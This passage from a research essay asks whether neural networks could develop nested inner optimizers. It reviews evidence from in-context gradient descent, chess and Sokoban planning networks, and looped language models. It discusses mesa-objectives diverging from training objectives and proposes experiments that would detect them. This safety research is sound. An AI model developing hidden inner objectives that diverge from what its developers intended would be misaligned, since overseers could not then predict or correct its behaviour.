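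If $\theta$ stands for the small model's weights, $\xi$ for the training part of the input and $\xi'$ for the rest, TINT goes through four stages. It runs the small model on $\xi$ and calculates the loss $\mathcal{L}$. It works backwards to get the gradient. It then updates the weights by a small step of size $\eta$,

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\big(f(\xi;\theta)\big),$$

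and runs the updated model to produce $f(\xi';\theta')$.

TINT's own weights do not change during a run, so the small model's weights enter as activations, in extra tokens placed before the text. Each extra token carries four rows of a weight matrix, so a 768 by 768 matrix takes up 192 tokens. TINT then multiplies weights by inputs using attention, the mechanism by which a transformer compares tokens and passes information between them. Multiplying two lists of 768 numbers this way takes 1.7 million of TINT's parameters, compared with at least 6.4 million in an older design that first copied the weights into a workspace. The older design would have needed trillions of parameters for the whole model.

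TINT also saves space by approximating the gradient. It estimates the gradient through layer normalization, the step that rescales activations, by running that step on two slightly different inputs and comparing the outputs. It ignores the part of the gradient that passes through the attention scores, which determine how much each token draws on the others. Within attention, it updates only the weights that determine what information tokens pass on. Panigrahi and colleagues estimate that an exact version would be orders of magnitude larger.

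"Trainable Transformer in Transformer" tests its design with two small language models, GPT-2 and OPT-125M. On ordinary text, it measures prediction error using perplexity, where lower is better. It also uses OPT-125M for seven classification tasks, such as deciding whether a review is positive.

| Test | Small model alone | Small model after ordinary fine-tuning | TINT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, GPT-2 (90 percent of the text used for training) | 23.3 | 22.2 | 22.6 |
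| Perplexity, OPT-125M (same proportion) | 28.0 | 27.4 | 27.4 |
| Average accuracy with no examples (percent) | 68.6 | 73.2 | 72.0 |
| Average accuracy with 32 examples (percent) | 50.5 | 74.6 | 76.4 |

TINT comes close to ordinary fine-tuning throughout, so its approximations evidently work. Its gain over the small model is harder to judge. With 32 examples, TINT's average is almost 26 points higher, although the improvement given in the paper's text is 12 to 16. Much of the 26-point gap exists because the small model did far worse with 32 examples in its prompt than with none. TINT's improvement over the small model's score with no examples is about 8 points. OPT-1.3B, an ordinary model similar in size to TINT, scored 75.3 percent with 32 examples, so TINT's internal training gave it only a slight advantage over that model. If that comparison is typical, training would do little to favor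 TINT's design over a conventional use of the same parameters.

TINT comes closer to meeting the condition for a second level than a network that fits a straight line to its examples, because it searches over the weights of a transformer, and some settings of those weights describe optimizers. But the small model is already trained, and TINT updates it at most three times. Three small updates are very unlikely to turn a program that does not search into one that does. If the small model could already search, that ability would come from its original training, and the result would be closer to nested search.

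Many more updates would require a much deeper network. For a single update, TINT must simulate a forward pass, a backward pass and another forward pass. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers, so even if TINT needed only one of its own layers to simulate each of these, one update would take 36 layers and three would take 84. $N$ updates would take $12(2N+1)$ layers, which is over 2,400 for a hundred updates. Panigrahi and colleagues stopped at three because further steps made the network so deep that testing it would take too much compute. The inner model's depth also limits its own optimization, since at 2 layers per step, its 12 layers could fit a search of at most six steps.

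TINT also differs from most language models, which only look back, by reading the training part of the input in both directions. It needs to see the next token to calculate the loss on a training token. Panigrahi and colleagues conclude that existing models could plausibly fine-tune a complex internal model while they run, though they acknowledge that their construction offers limited insight into what existing models do. It shows that 2 billion parameters are enough for such fine-tuning, but it is little evidence about whether gradient descent would ever produce such an arrangement. Training could more plausibly produce simpler forms of gradient descent on examples in the input.

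### What models manage without writing anything down

Experiments on trained models suggest a much tighter limit than the number of layers does. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu (2026) tested how many planning steps a model can do in a single forward pass. The tasks involved finding a path through a graph (a set of points joined by links), and the graph determined how many steps the answer required. Training rewarded only the final answer, so the models had to discover a method themselves.

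Tiny transformers trained from scratch discovered methods for up to three steps. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five, and GPT-5.4 reached seven with a few worked examples in its prompt. An enormous increase in model size therefore added only a few steps.

Qwen3-32B has 64 layers, so five steps works out to roughly 13 layers per step, compared with 2 in the illustrative budget. At that rate, the 20 inner steps of the two-level search would take about 256 layers. That estimate is probably too high, because models that had learned a method on problems of up to five steps could apply it to problems of up to eight. This suggests that at least some of the difficulty was in discovering the method, not in having enough layers to run it.

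A later experiment, in *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* (2026), strengthens this interpretation. It uses graphs in which several branches of equal length start from one point. The prompt lists the links in shuffled order and names the end of one branch, and the model has to trace that branch back one link at a time. With ordinary fine-tuning on final answers, models again managed only a few steps. The researchers then added a small component, used only during training, that tried to read each intermediate step from the network's last layer. This extra feedback let models solve several times as many steps on the same training budget.

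The layers could therefore hold longer chains than training on answers alone could find, which is evidence against treating Xu's figures as a firm ceiling. But it also makes an accidental second level look less likely, because someone who knew the right intermediate steps had to supply them. Nobody would supply the steps of a search for an inner optimizer that nobody intended to create.

Even two steps can be too many when the information is in the weights instead of the prompt. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes fine-tuning models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts and then asking questions that require combining two facts, such as where a fictional person's spouse was born. Because the facts were invented, the models could not have already memorized the answers. They failed to combine two invented facts but could succeed when one of the two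 was a real-world fact.

A possible explanation is that the model needs copies of a fact at several depths. If training stores a new fact only in early layers, a model that works out the spouse's name in a middle layer can no longer look up the birthplace. Facts that are common in ordinary training text may be available at more depths. An inner search procedure would have the same problem if it existed only at one depth but had to run at another as part of the outer search.

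All of these tasks test whether a model can carry out a chain of dependent steps. A search needs such a chain, but each step also has to score a candidate and keep the best one so far. Tracing a branch backwards involves no comparison of candidates, so a model that can trace seven links may be unable to run a seven-step search.

The measurements may also underestimate what models can do. Gould and colleagues recently estimated how long a task models can complete without written reasoning, but Sheffield and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether a model that fails such a test lacks the ability or just doesn't try hard to find the answer when it has to respond at once. Heavy fine-tuning would get more effort out of the model but might also teach it new abilities. Partly for this reason, Sheffield and colleagues prefer to track depth, which developers can calculate before training a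 model.

### What would count as evidence

The smallest search that could select another search is not far from the number of steps Xu measured. Suppose that a network tests candidate procedures in two rounds, that each test is a search of two steps, and that the winner then runs for two steps on the real problem. The chain is

$$2 \times 2 + 2 = 6$$

steps long, or 8 if scoring the candidates takes one step in each round. GPT-5.4 managed seven of a simpler kind. So a minimal second level is roughly at the edge of what current models can do in one pass, and the 58-layer version, with 24 search steps, is well beyond what anyone has shown them discovering for themselves.

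No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether a model can identify the right search method and run it within a single forward pass. A suitable test would give the model several solved puzzles that follow unfamiliar rules, then an unsolved one to answer immediately. Each set of rules would call for a different search method. The experimenters could separately vary how many rounds of trial it takes to identify the right method and how many steps that method needs on the new puzzle. They would also have to check that the model can do each half of the task alone, by naming the method for it in some runs and asking it only to identify the method in others.

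A second level of optimization would seem out of reach in a single forward pass if models could do each half of the task separately but not combine them, even with more layers and with feedback on every intermediate step during training. Failure after ordinary training would be much weaker evidence, because the branch-tracing models failed in the same way until researchers changed the training method.

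If a model trained only on final answers could solve puzzles with truly new rules, a second level would be plausible but not proven, since the model might have learned a single general search that handles every set of rules. Training otherwise identical networks with 20, 40 and 80 layers could help distinguish the two possibilities. If a network tests methods one after another, each additional round should require another block of layers about as long as the inner search. A general search already built by training would not need to test methods, so the number of layers it needs should depend mainly on the length of the final search.

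## What has been found inside networks that answer in a single pass

Researchers have looked inside trained networks for optimization within a single forward pass. The best-supported findings are that some networks fit a model to examples in the input and some look ahead to later moves or words. Either kind of network could be a first-level optimizer. Whether it could give rise to a second-level optimizer depends on what the network is choosing among.

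### One attention layer, one step of descent

*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that a single layer of linear attention can carry out a step of gradient descent on the examples in its input. Linear attention is a simplified form of attention that omits the softmax, the operation that normally turns comparison scores into proportions.

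Suppose the input contains the pairs (1, 2) and (3, 6), followed by the number 4. The rule is to double, so the right answer is 8. To learn the rule by gradient descent, start with the model $y = wx$ at $w = 0$ and measure its error on the $N$ examples by

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_i (w x_i - y_i)^2.$$

One step of size $\eta$ moves the slope to

$$w_1 = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i.$$

With $\eta = 0.1$, this is $0.05 \times (2 \times 1 + 6 \times 3) = 1$, so the model predicts 4 for the input 4.

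The attention layer reaches the same prediction without ever calculating the slope. The token for the new input multiplies its own value by the $x$ of each example, which gives scores of 4 and 12. It then uses these scores to weight the examples' $y$ values, adds them up and scales the result:

$$0.05 \times (4 \times 2 + 12 \times 6) = 4.$$

In the same operation, the layer replaces each example's $y$ with the remaining error, so 2 becomes 1 and 6 becomes 3. A second layer can repeat the procedure on these errors and add its result to the first layer's.

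| Layers | Slope implied by the prediction | Remaining errors on the examples | Prediction for 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 and 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 and 1.5 | 6 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.25 and 0.75 | 7 |

This shows only that suitable weights exist. To find out whether training produces them, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer on random regression problems with ten inputs and ten examples each. Its predictions almost exactly matched those of one gradient step. After correcting for a difference in scale, they could average the trained weights with the hand-set ones and get the same loss. The trained layer and gradient descent also failed in the same way on inputs larger than any in training. When they applied the layer repeatedly with a smaller step size, its loss fell just as it does under repeated gradient descent.

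The match is impressive, but the architecture allows few alternatives. A linear attention layer can only add up products of its inputs, and a gradient step on squared error is a sum of that form. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that, on data from linear regression problems, such a layer reaches its lowest possible loss by implementing one gradient step. The match is therefore weak evidence about whether training would produce gradient descent in a network with a less restrictive architecture.

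Deeper networks are better evidence on that point, though they match gradient descent less closely. Five-layer networks did better than five steps of plain gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues reproduced their behaviour with a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at each step, which speeds up learning when the loss is much steeper in some directions than in others. This required tuning ten additional parameters, and rescaling was no longer enough to make the trained and hand-set weights interchangeable. The agreement was weaker still in networks with softmax attention and the other standard parts of a transformer.

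### An inner objective carried into the wrong task

The 2022 networks trained on nothing but regression problems, so one could say that their designers had asked for a learning algorithm. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* removed that request. Its networks learned only to predict the next item in sequences from simulated physical systems, with a new system for each sequence. The paper proposes that they fit a matrix $\Phi$ that turns each observation $s_{t'}$ into the next one, by reducing

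$$L_t(\Phi) = \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'}\rVert^2.$$

To do this, a network first has to put each observation and its successor in the same token, and the early layers did learn to copy neighbouring observations together. The errors of a seven-layer transformer closely followed those of seven steps of an algorithm that the researchers had derived in advance. Because they had tuned that algorithm to predict as well as possible, not to resemble the network, the agreement is more convincing than in the 2022 paper. For simplified networks with only linear attention, they could replace the 3,200 parameters of each attention head with a 16-parameter formula. However, they found the formula hard to interpret as gradient descent, and they had to rely on indirect evidence for what the deeper networks were doing.

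The most revealing result is an error the trained networks made when the researchers gave them ordinary regression problems, written as a sequence of inputs and answers. In the sequence 1, 2, 3, 6, the real examples are 1→2 and 3→6. A network that pairs every item with its successor also learns from 2→3, which is meaningless. The networks improved with more examples but did worse than they could have, and their loss briefly rose before it fell. Predicting each item from the one before was a good objective in training, and the networks still used it where it no longer suited the task. This is a harmless, small-scale version of the divergence between base objective and mesa-objective that Hubinger and colleagues describe. Performance improved considerably when the researchers inserted a specially trained token between the pairs.

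These networks search over a set of numbers, the entries of $\Phi$. Layers that transform the data first can extend the method to curves, as von Oswald and colleagues demonstrated with sine waves in 2022. But the inner model is still a weighted sum of features that training has fixed, so this search cannot find a second optimizer, just as a search for a slope and intercept could not.

### Inner optimizers by design

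If transformers approximate least-squares fitting over many layers, a layer that computes the exact solution should help. The 2023 paper introduced one, called the mesa-layer. At each position, it finds the matrix that minimizes squared error on the sequence so far, plus a small penalty on large matrix entries. It updates this solution with a formula as each item arrives, instead of using gradient descent. A network with one ordinary attention layer and one mesa-layer outperformed the seven-layer transformers on the simulated systems.

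*MesaNet* (2025) takes this approach to language modelling. On one group of four benchmarks, its mesa-layer model averaged 40.6 points, compared with 42.2 for an ordinary transformer and 40.2 for DeltaNet, a related design with a single built-in gradient step per item. Exact inner optimization therefore works on real text, but it gave no advantage over standard attention on these benchmarks.

A mesa-layer's designers chose its objective and the method of minimizing it, and training decides only what to use as inputs and targets. So despite its name, the layer isn't evidence that mesa-optimizers arise by themselves. One mesa-layer does what would otherwise take many layers, so a network built this way would have more layers left for an outer search. But that search would call a solver that people supplied, and the solver returns a matrix rather than a program that searches.

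### Do language models do the same?

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi's *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) argues that results from small, specially trained networks don't carry over to language models. Among its objections is that the 2022 construction, whose weights were set by hand, would need more than 99.99 percent of the entries in certain matrices to be zero in a model of LLaMA's size, but LLaMA's real weights are far less sparse. The construction also divides by the number of examples, and nothing explains how a model would obtain that number.

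The sparsity objection is weaker than it looks. Von Oswald and colleagues had pointed out that only the products of certain matrices need to match their construction, and two matrices full of non-zero numbers can have a sparse product. A language model could also implement gradient descent in some other way.

The objection about order is harder to answer. Gradient descent on a batch of examples gives the same result in any order, whereas language models often change their answers when the examples in the prompt appear in a different order. This could be partly because language models process each token using only the tokens before it, so even gradient descent carried out layer by layer would depend on the order. But Shen and colleagues also tested versions of gradient descent that depend on order, and found LLaMA-7B considerably more sensitive to order than any of them.

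They then compared the two kinds of learning directly by giving LLaMA-7B up to eight examples of a text-classification task in its prompt and separately fine-tuning it on the same examples. The next words favoured by the two methods overlapped less than those favoured after two prompts with the same examples in different orders. Fine-tuning on eight examples also worked badly. It reached 42 percent accuracy on a news-classification task, and needed 512 examples to reach 69 percent.

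The hypothesis predicts an inner model much smaller than the network that contains it, so fine-tuning the whole network doesn't quite match it. Shen and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned selected weights in a single layer and got similar results, but they couldn't test every part of the network where an inner model might be. They describe the equivalence as an open hypothesis. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025), a theoretical paper, proposes that transformers may learn to classify examples by a form of gradient descent that relies on a measure of similarity between inputs. That would extend the theory to another type of task, but it wouldn't settle what happens in a model trained on ordinary text.

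Shen and colleagues suggest that a language model may use the examples to recognize the task and then apply what it learned in training. If so, much of in-context learning would involve no runtime optimization, and therefore no first-level search that could produce a second.

### Looking ahead in chess

One source of evidence is Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that combines a hand-written tree search with a neural network that was not built for research on learned optimization. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) studies the network without the search. The network takes in a position and suggests a move after a single forward pass. It has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it plays at a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess.

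They collected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker version of it doesn't. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White delivers checkmate with a rook on h4. If the network looks ahead, then h4 should matter to its choice of the knight move, although no piece goes there until the third move. (Each player's turn counts as one move here.)

Leela processes each square of the board as a separate token, so the researchers could intervene on one square at a time. They made a small change to the position that altered the best move, ran the network on the changed position, and copied the activations for a single square into a run on the original. They also disabled particular connections between squares. The table gives the resulting drop in the log odds of the right move, and the probability a move that started at 50 percent would have after a drop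 of that size.

| Intervention | Drop in log odds | A 50 percent move falls to |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the square of the third move, at layer 10 | 1.88 on average | 13 percent |
| Replace whichever unrelated square matters most, at layer 10 | 0.55 on average | 37 percent |
| Disable one connection from the third move's square to the first move's square | Over 1.5 in more than 10 percent of puzzles | 18 percent or less |
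| Disable connections that trace where the third move's piece could go next | At least 1.5 in 60 percent of puzzles | 18 percent or less |

The connection in the third row is one of about 1.5 million in the network, and it carries information from a later move back to the current decision. Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe, a small model that predicts a particular fact from the activations. It identified where the third move would go with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. The information must therefore come mostly from Leela rather than the probe.

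Search requires comparing lines of play, not just looking ahead along one, and Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether Leela does this. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested it on 609 puzzles in which Leela has no clear preference between two good first moves. Disrupting the square of one first move made Leela more likely to choose the other. Disrupting the third move of one line often had the same effect, as expected if Leela compares the two lines. Cruz also found traces of moves up to the seventh, though these grew faint. The same components seemed to handle the third, fifth and seventh moves when the moves stood in similar relation to one another. Cruz couldn't rule out sophisticated pattern matching as an explanation.

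Both studies also looked for the opponent's replies but found much less evidence of them. A board-game network with nested search would look for the best reply to each of its own moves, so the squares of those replies should matter. In Jenner and colleagues' experiments, the square of the second move was not comparably important. Cruz could read some information about replies from the activations but found no case in which a reply on a square of its own had a significant direct effect. The replies in these puzzles may be too obvious to need a search. Leela therefore provides evidence for a small search over moves, but not for another search inside it.

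Leela's training also makes it an unusually favourable case. The network learned to imitate the results of a hand-written tree search, so its training examples already reflected extensive looking ahead. Vendrov had this reservation about AlphaZero's network, and it applies to Leela too.

### When look-ahead finds the move and the network plays another

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that Leela would choose if it stopped after each layer. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, an intermediate layer had the solution but the final output was a different move. Some of these puzzles were checkmates that required looking only one step ahead.

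Leela got these puzzles wrong because its later layers favoured safer moves, not because its look-ahead failed. When Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments on these puzzles, they found much the same pattern, with somewhat smaller effects. About 87 percent of the solutions involved sacrificing a piece, and in 68 percent of cases Leela chose a quiet move instead. When the researchers pushed the network's activations away from this preference for safety, it solved 71.7 percent of the puzzles it had got wrong.

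This complicates the idea that Leela has a mesa-objective. Besides suggesting moves, the network estimates the chance of winning from any position. In 97 percent of these puzzles, it rated the position after the right move above the position after the move it suggested. A mesa-optimizer in the strict sense picks the candidate that scores highest on its own criterion. Leela has something like a criterion and a search, but its choice also depends on learned tendencies that can outweigh both. Likewise, finding a second-level search procedure inside a network wouldn't show that the procedure controls what the network does.

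### Planning a rhyme

A language model produces one token per forward pass, so it could in principle choose each word without planning the next. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's small commercial model, plans ahead when it writes rhyming verse. Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* describes an example in which the first line ends with "grab it". Activity associated with the word "rabbit" appeared by the line break, before the model began the second line.

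Lindsey and colleagues tested this by suppressing the activity for the planned word and adding activity for another, which changed how the second line ended. The intervention worked only at the line break. That makes a coincidence unlikely, because a word merely associated with the poem's subject should have been about as easy to influence at other tokens.

Several possible rhyming words became active at once, which is compatible with a search over words, but the network may also have retrieved words with the right sound and used the most strongly associated one. One would want evidence that the network scores each rhyme by how good a line it would allow before calling this optimization. Even then, the search would produce a word, which is not itself an optimizer.

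These cases cover a very small part of what language models do. Anthropic acknowledges in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that it doesn't understand how models do most of what they do. That no one has found a second level is therefore weak evidence that there isn't one. Researchers have also mostly found algorithms that they already knew how to describe. Jenner and colleagues chose chess partly because people know how to write chess engines and so know what to look for. A procedure that a network built at runtime might not resemble any known algorithm.

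### Choosing among learning procedures

*Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) comes closest to a second level. It shows that a transformer can choose among several learning procedures based on the data in its input, which the paper calls in-context algorithm selection. One method is validation, in which the network runs several procedures on some of the examples, checks their predictions on the others, and uses whichever did best.

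A small invented case shows how this works. Suppose the network has two ways to fit $y = wx$. Both use the formula

$$w = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i x_i^2 + \lambda},$$

but procedure A sets $\lambda = 0$ and trusts the data completely, while procedure B sets $\lambda = 2$ and pulls the slope towards zero, which helps when the data are noisy. The network fits both to the pairs (1, 3) and (1, 1), and keeps (2, 2.2) for checking.

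| Procedure | Fitted slope | Prediction for 2 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ($\lambda = 0$) | 2 | 4 | 3.24 |
| B ($\lambda = 2$) | 1 | 2 | 0.04 |

B wins, and the network uses a slope of 1 for the next input. This has the outward form of a second level. The outer process compares procedures by an explicit score, and each procedure looks for the slope that best meets a criterion of its own. (Here a formula gives that slope directly, so a strict reader wouldn't call either procedure a search. Replacing the formula with gradient descent would make the case somewhat stronger.)

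It lacks an optimizer that the network found. Training wrote both procedures into the weights, and both run on every input whether or not the network uses their results. If someone removed the validation step, A and B would still be there, so neither is a mesa-mesa-optimizer in the strict sense.

Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization in bits, and by that measure the outer choice contributes little. Picking one of two procedures takes one bit, and picking one of sixteen takes four. Specifying a working search procedure from scratch would take far more, and here training supplied all of those bits. Algorithm selection therefore sits between the board-game network, which always finds replies by the same method, and a network that constructs a method for the situation.

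This boundary could be less clear if the network had more procedures to choose from. Suppose training provided ten components that the network could chain together in any sequence of five. That would allow 100,000 procedures, or about 17 bits of choice, which is too many for the weights to store separately. Training would have tried only some of them. If the network found a new sequence that worked and that performed a search, it would be reasonable to call that sequence a second-level optimizer built from standard parts.

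There is no evidence that trained networks do this. *Transformers as Statisticians* supports its claims with explicit constructions and experiments on the outputs of trained networks, and leaves the networks' internal workings to future research. A trained network might match a selector's performance without selecting anything. In the example above, it could use a single procedure that estimates how noisy the data are and adjusts $\lambda$ smoothly.

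Algorithm selection gives some support to those who expect further levels of optimization. The network can test all its candidate procedures at once, and it doesn't need to rerun the best one if each has already produced an answer for the new input. But it can do this only because it has the procedures in advance.

### What an interpretability result would have to show

To establish a second level, researchers would need to find an inner objective, a search over programs that uses it, and a program found by that search that itself runs a search. The puzzles with unfamiliar rules from the previous section would suit this work, because experimenters would know which method each set of rules requires and could look for it.

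Evidence for the inner objective would be activations that score each candidate procedure by how well it accounts for the solved puzzles. Researchers would have to change these scores as well as read them with a probe, since a network can hold information that it doesn't use. If they copied in scores from a run where the examples favoured a different procedure, the network should switch to that procedure and give that procedure's answer. As Leela's forgotten checkmates show, they would have to check this in the final output and not just in the layer where the comparison takes place.

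To show that the network searches over programs rather than a fixed set of stored procedures, the experimenters could leave some procedures out of training while including all their parts in other combinations. A network that stores whole procedures should fail on puzzles that require the omitted ones, or apply the nearest procedure it has. The experimenters could also disable small groups of connections. This should remove one procedure and spare the rest if each has its own place in the weights, but should make several fail together if the network assembles them from common parts.

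Researchers would then need to test the found program itself. They could copy the activations that seem to encode it into a run that contains a new puzzle but no solved examples. If the activations hold a procedure rather than only the answer to the old puzzle, the network should solve the new puzzle by the same method. Within that run, the researchers would look for a comparison of candidate solutions, as Cruz did with lines of play, and for a criterion they could alter. Changing "fewest steps" to "fewest turns", for example, should lead to a different route through the same maze.

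A successful transfer could still mislead, because the activations might contain only a label that selects one of the network's stored routines. To rule this out, the same experiment has to work with a procedure left out of training. The network would have no stored routine for that procedure, so a label alone couldn't produce the right search.

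## Whether recurrence and long contexts make room for a further level

A search that finds and runs another search needs enough serial steps to do both, and enough memory to hold the search it finds. A longer input gives a transformer more memory but no more serial steps. Recurrence, in which a network runs the same layers again on their own output, adds serial steps. In the recurrent networks that researchers have examined most closely, the added steps have extended the first search.

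### Memory is not serial depth

Each layer of a transformer can use only the results of lower layers, so an 80-layer model that reads a million tokens still has a longest chain of about 80 layers. Let $D(t, l)$ be the longest chain of layers behind the result for token $t$ at layer $l$, with $D(t, 0) = 0$. Then

$$D(t, l) = 1 + \max_{s \le t} D(s, l-1) = l.$$

The token's position $t$ drops out, so the millionth token has no longer a chain behind it than the first.

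A recurrent network carries its state from one step to the next. If the top layer's output feeds into the bottom layer at the next step, a network with $L$ layers applies $L \times t$ layers in sequence over $t$ steps. For example, a three-layer network applies 3,000 layers in sequence over 1,000 steps.

A longer input still gives a network more examples to learn from, more parallel computation and more storage. If a model packed weights into tokens as densely as the hand-built TINT does, 125 million weights would take up about 41,000 tokens, a small part of a million-token context. A long context could therefore hold a large program, and it suits a network that tests many candidate programs at once. But a program that needs 100 layers in sequence can't run in a single 80-layer pass, however long the context is.

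### A second search or a longer first one?

Hubinger and colleagues argue that the ability to save and recall information favours mesa-optimizers. A network that can store intermediate results doesn't have to finish a computation before its next output, which eases the implicit time penalty that a fixed number of layers imposes. They give a recurrent network as a simple example and, as an extreme one, a network that keeps its state from one episode to the next, which they called "completely hypothetical" in 2019.

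Their argument concerns a first level. Extra time could let a network run a second search, or it could let the network run the same search for longer. Suppose that a network has $T$ serial steps and a search method that training supplied. It can use all $T$ steps on that method, or spend $c$ of them finding a better one and run that for the remaining $T - c$. Finding a new method pays only if it gets more done per step by a factor of more than

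$$\frac{T}{T - c}.$$

With $c = 20$, the required speed-up falls quickly as time increases:

| Serial steps available | Steps left to run the new method | Speed-up needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 3 times |
| 60 | 40 | 1.5 times |
| 600 | 580 | 1.03 times |

Recurrence favours a second level in this respect, but a faster method has to exist, the network has to be able to find it in 20 steps, and training must not have supplied it already. A network that met the same kind of problem millions of times in training could have the faster method in its weights and use all its steps to run it.

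Repeating layers also means the network doesn't need copies at different depths. A recurrent network could store one ten-layer block of the example two-level search and run it five times. This makes the argument from compression somewhat stronger again, but the inner search would still be part of the weights, so the argument mainly supports expecting nested search.

### Recurrent networks that play Sokoban

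Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained recurrent networks to play Sokoban by reinforcement learning, without giving them the rules of the game or a search procedure. Their main design stacks three layers and runs the stack three times before each move. Because the network also keeps its state between moves, its computation can pass through 1,080 layers in sequence over a 120-move level.

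This network solved 99 percent of ordinary test levels, compared with 96 percent for a large network without recurrence. Its success on medium-difficulty levels also rose by about 5 percent when Guez and colleagues gave it extra time by holding the player still for up to ten steps at the start. A simpler recurrent network did not improve with the extra steps, so recurrence alone doesn't ensure that a network can use them.

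Later work located the plans that this behaviour suggested. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to predict, from the activations for each square, which way the agent would next push a box off it and from which side the agent would next step onto it. Together, the predictions traced routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate when the network had five extra steps, which is 15 more runs through the stack.

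They then tried to alter the agent's plans in levels they had built with a short route and a long one. They added the probes' vectors to the activations to mark the short route as unused and direct the agent down the long one. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the long route for each layer they changed.

| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redirect the agent | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
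| The same with random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Redirect a box | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| The same with random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The agent therefore acts on these plans. It began to benefit from extra time at about the same point in training as the plans appeared. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban network without recurrence, so recurrence isn't necessary for this kind of first level.

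In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that six extra steps raised success by 4.7 percent, but that success declined slightly beyond 16. They also noticed that the agent often walks in a circle before it touches a box. The plan improves about 60 percent faster during these circles than at comparable moments, and forcing the agent to wait six steps at the start removes about three quarters of the early circles. Most of the circling therefore seems to be a way of getting more computation.

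This happens despite a penalty on time. The network loses 0.1 points per step and earns 10 for finishing a level, so a six-step circle loses 0.6 points and is worth taking if it raises the chance of finishing by six percentage points. (The true threshold is lower, because the network keeps losing points on an unsolved level until the episode ends.) Training kept the extra computation because it raised the total reward, and the network used it to extend its plan of moves.

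### What the Sokoban search produces

In the 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and choose the one with the highest predicted value. They had found no value for each plan in the activations, and no relation between the thinking time a level needed and the number of positions A* examined to solve it.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) gave a different account of the network, based on a closer look at its weights. The network's hidden state has 96 channels, each a map of the board. In 59 of them, a high value on a square generally means that a box or the agent will move in a certain direction from there. The weights extend a route a few squares at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back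 along a route and erase it. When two routes from the same square remain, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one is left. When the researchers disabled the connections responsible for this suppression, both routes stayed active.

Taufeeque and colleagues take this as proof that agentic mesa-optimizers exist. The competing routes resolve part of the earlier doubt, but it is less clear that the network represents an objective. Training penalizes every step, yet the strength of a route doesn't reflect its length. Shorter routes usually win because they connect to the target sooner. Some of the network's preferences are therefore built into how the search runs rather than into a criterion for judging candidate routes. On a strict reading of the definition, the network is a borderline optimizer, though a much clearer case than a network that fits a line.

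The network's search did not produce another optimizer, because its candidates are routes, and a route can't search for anything. Nested search would have been possible if the network had compared ways of assigning boxes to targets and called a route-finder to evaluate each one. But competition between routes could explain why the network sometimes changes a box's target midway through planning, so there is no need to suppose a separate outer search.

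None of these studies looked for a second level, but the 2025 results limit how much one could do. Erasing the stored values in the 59 path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6 percent. Erasing those in the other 37 channels, including 21 that the researchers could not interpret, reduced it by 10.5 percent. An undiscovered optimizer in those 37 channels would contribute little to long-term planning, at least if it had to store anything between steps.

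A failure on larger boards is more informative. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues adapted the network to boards bigger than the 10-by-10 ones in its training and tested it on long zigzag corridors. It solved these up to 15 by 15 but failed from 16 by 16 upwards, however many thinking steps it had. The following year, they multiplied the weights that extend routes by a factor of 1.4, and the network solved a 40-by-40 level. This small change to the search procedure let the network find long routes, but when it had only been given extra time, it had kept running the same search without making an equivalent change.

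That is some evidence that a second level needs more than additional serial steps to arise. The evidence is limited, because training on small boards with one set of rules put no pressure on the network to learn how to adjust its own search.

### Loops and latent reasoning in language models

A looped language model runs some of its layers several times before it produces each token. If a model has 40 layers and loops 30 of them, running those 30 four times makes it 130 layers deep. Running them seven times makes it 220 layers deep, which is more than the 210 that the illustrative three-level search required.

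The usable depth may be smaller. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) uses "effective depth" for the point beyond which further blocks of layers stop changing the prediction. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), extra loops greatly improved a proof-of-concept looped model's performance on reasoning tasks, but the model's state settled after a number of loops that varied with the input, and loops beyond that point change little.

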